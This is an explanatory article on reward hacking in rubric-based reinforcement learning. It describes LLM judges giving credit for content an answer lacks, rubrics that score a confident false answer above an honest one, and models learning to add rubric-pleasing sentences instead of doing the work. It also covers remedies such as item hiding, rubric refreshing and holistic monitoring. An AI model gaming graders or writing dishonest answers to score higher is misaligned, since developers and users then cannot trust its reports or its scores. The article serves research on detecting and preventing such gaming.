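| Attempt | Items passed | Reward | $A_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three full runs, with the variation measured and the limitations analysed | 5 | 1.0 | +0.90 |
| One full run, plus the two sentences | 5 | 1.0 | +0.90 |
| One full run, without the two sentences | 3 | 0.6 | −1.51 |
| A run that crashed after ten epochs, reported honestly, plus the two sentences | 4 | 0.8 | −0.30 |

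Adding the two sentences raises the reward as much as doing two extra training runs and a proper analysis. The full run without the two sentences gets the lowest reward, and training discourages it five times as strongly as the crashed run. If the judge passed the last two items only when the report actually addressed them, the rewards would be 1.0, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, and the crashed run would get the lowest reward.

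### Credit for missing content

Real judges make this mistake often. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues measured what share of the items the training judge had just started passing were rejected by all three frontier models. With GPT-4o mini as the training judge, that share rose from 39 to 65 per cent on medical questions. With a stronger training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent.

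They then classified all 53,447 wrong credits from their four main training runs. In 36 per cent, an item had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35 per cent, the judge credited something the answer only implied or left out. In the remaining 29 per cent, the answer was too imprecise, usually matching only the item's general topic. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, in nearly the same proportions.

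Splitting compound items into single questions should prevent many of the partial matches, but it wouldn't stop a judge from accepting an answer that only mentions the topic. Mahmoud and colleagues used one call to judge all of an answer's items, as did Yang and colleagues, so some of the errors may have come from judging many items at once. Neither study tested whether separate calls would have led to fewer errors.

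In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested whether credit depends on content. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for an item and had GPT-5.5 remove everything that satisfied the item, leaving only general statements. As judges, GPT-4o mini still gave credit in 82 per cent of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 70 per cent. In one example, an item required the model to ask where a patient lived. The answer only noted that guidelines differ between regions, and the judge passed it.

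### Rubrics that reward a false answer

A judge can apply every rubric item correctly and still reward a false answer if the rubric is wrong. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) had models write rubrics for questions that the supplied evidence couldn't answer. One question required a single, unhedged probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The evidence included no prevention trials, so an honest answer had to explain that the evidence gave no basis for a probability.

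The rubric, written by a Claude Sonnet model, gave 20 points for answering 0.0 per cent, on the reasoning that no trials meant no effect, and another 30 for giving one number without hedging. An answer of 0.0 per cent scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

Qin and colleagues counted a rubric as exploited if a dishonest answer, written by a model that had read the rubric, scored at least as high as the honest one. This happened on 8 to 26 per cent of 150 questions, depending on which of eleven models wrote the rubrics. On 45 harder questions, it happened at least 36 per cent of the time, whichever model wrote the rubrics. It never happened on these questions when the rubrics were based on a prepared statement of what the evidence allowed. The questions can therefore be graded safely if the rubric writer recognises that they have no answer.

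The exact rates are uncertain because they depend on the test used to decide whether an answer is dishonest. For one set of 45 rubrics and answers, three versions of that test gave rates of 33, 67 and 76 per cent. The study also didn't train a model on the rubrics, so it measures how easily a capable model can exploit them on purpose, not how often training would lead to the same answers.

### Remedies

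A stronger training judge gives credit wrongly less often, but it can't penalise a fault that no item covers. Mahmoud and colleagues used the stronger training judge in the run where their judges preferred the untrained model on 78 per cent of questions.

Changing how the items are combined helps somewhat. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, giving points for a group of items only if the answer met all of them raised the final score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 34.9. Having the judge read the same list and give one overall grade raised the final score to 36.7. Both results are still far below the untrained model's 54.1, although that model's cautious answers left out much of what the detailed checklists required. Limiting the length of answers made little difference.

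To counter this, Yang and colleagues hide a random share of the items at each training step, so that no shortcut is rewarded every time. In the example with five items, a step that hid the two easy ones would give rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0.67, and the crashed run would come last. But averaged over every possible choice of two hidden items, the crashed run would still get 0.8 and the full run without the two sentences 0.6, so the incentive would remain, though it would be less steady.

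Hiding about half the items raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 50.4 to 57.4 per cent on science questions and from 28.2 to 30.1 per cent on medical ones. This required no extra calls. The science score still fell 16 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points when nothing was hidden. On medical questions, hiding 60 per cent of the items was slightly worse than hiding none.

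Another option is to refresh the rubric as training exposes its weaknesses. After each stage of training, Fan and Yoon's system uses the model's latest answers to reword vague items. It might change "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". The system keeps a revision only if the new wording preserves the original requirement and brings the judge closer to reference verdicts on cases set aside for testing. Accuracy on a set of medical research questions was 6 to 20 points higher than with a fixed judge and rubric. The method also changes the scoring, the weights and the training questions, so this gain doesn't measure the effect of refreshing alone.

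The reference verdicts are an important safeguard. Asgari and colleagues warn that if a model revises the rubric used to train another model of its own family, the rubric may come to reward that family's preferences instead of good work.

An independent holistic grade is useful because it can show when training has started to do harm, which none of these remedies can do. It should stay out of the reward, because the model could learn to exploit it as well. Yang and colleagues' stronger judge cost about 20 times as much per token as the training judge, which is too expensive for grading every answer but affordable every 20 steps. A developer who watched its score could have kept the version of the medical model saved around step 240. Choosing among saved versions by their grade also optimizes for the grade to some extent, but far less than thousands of training updates would.

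One holistic judge may not be enough. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judge models compared a model's science answers from before and after training without seeing a rubric. One judge preferred the answers from before training in 1 per cent of pairs, and the other preferred them in 90 per cent. When judges disagree that much, the developer needs experts to read a sample of the answers.

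Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This difference shrank as training improved the model. With the weak training judge, it stopped shrinking at about the time the frontier models' score peaked, while the training reward kept rising. Developers could test such warning signs in a setting like the one in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where researchers plant known biases in the reward to pinpoint when a model starts to exploit them.
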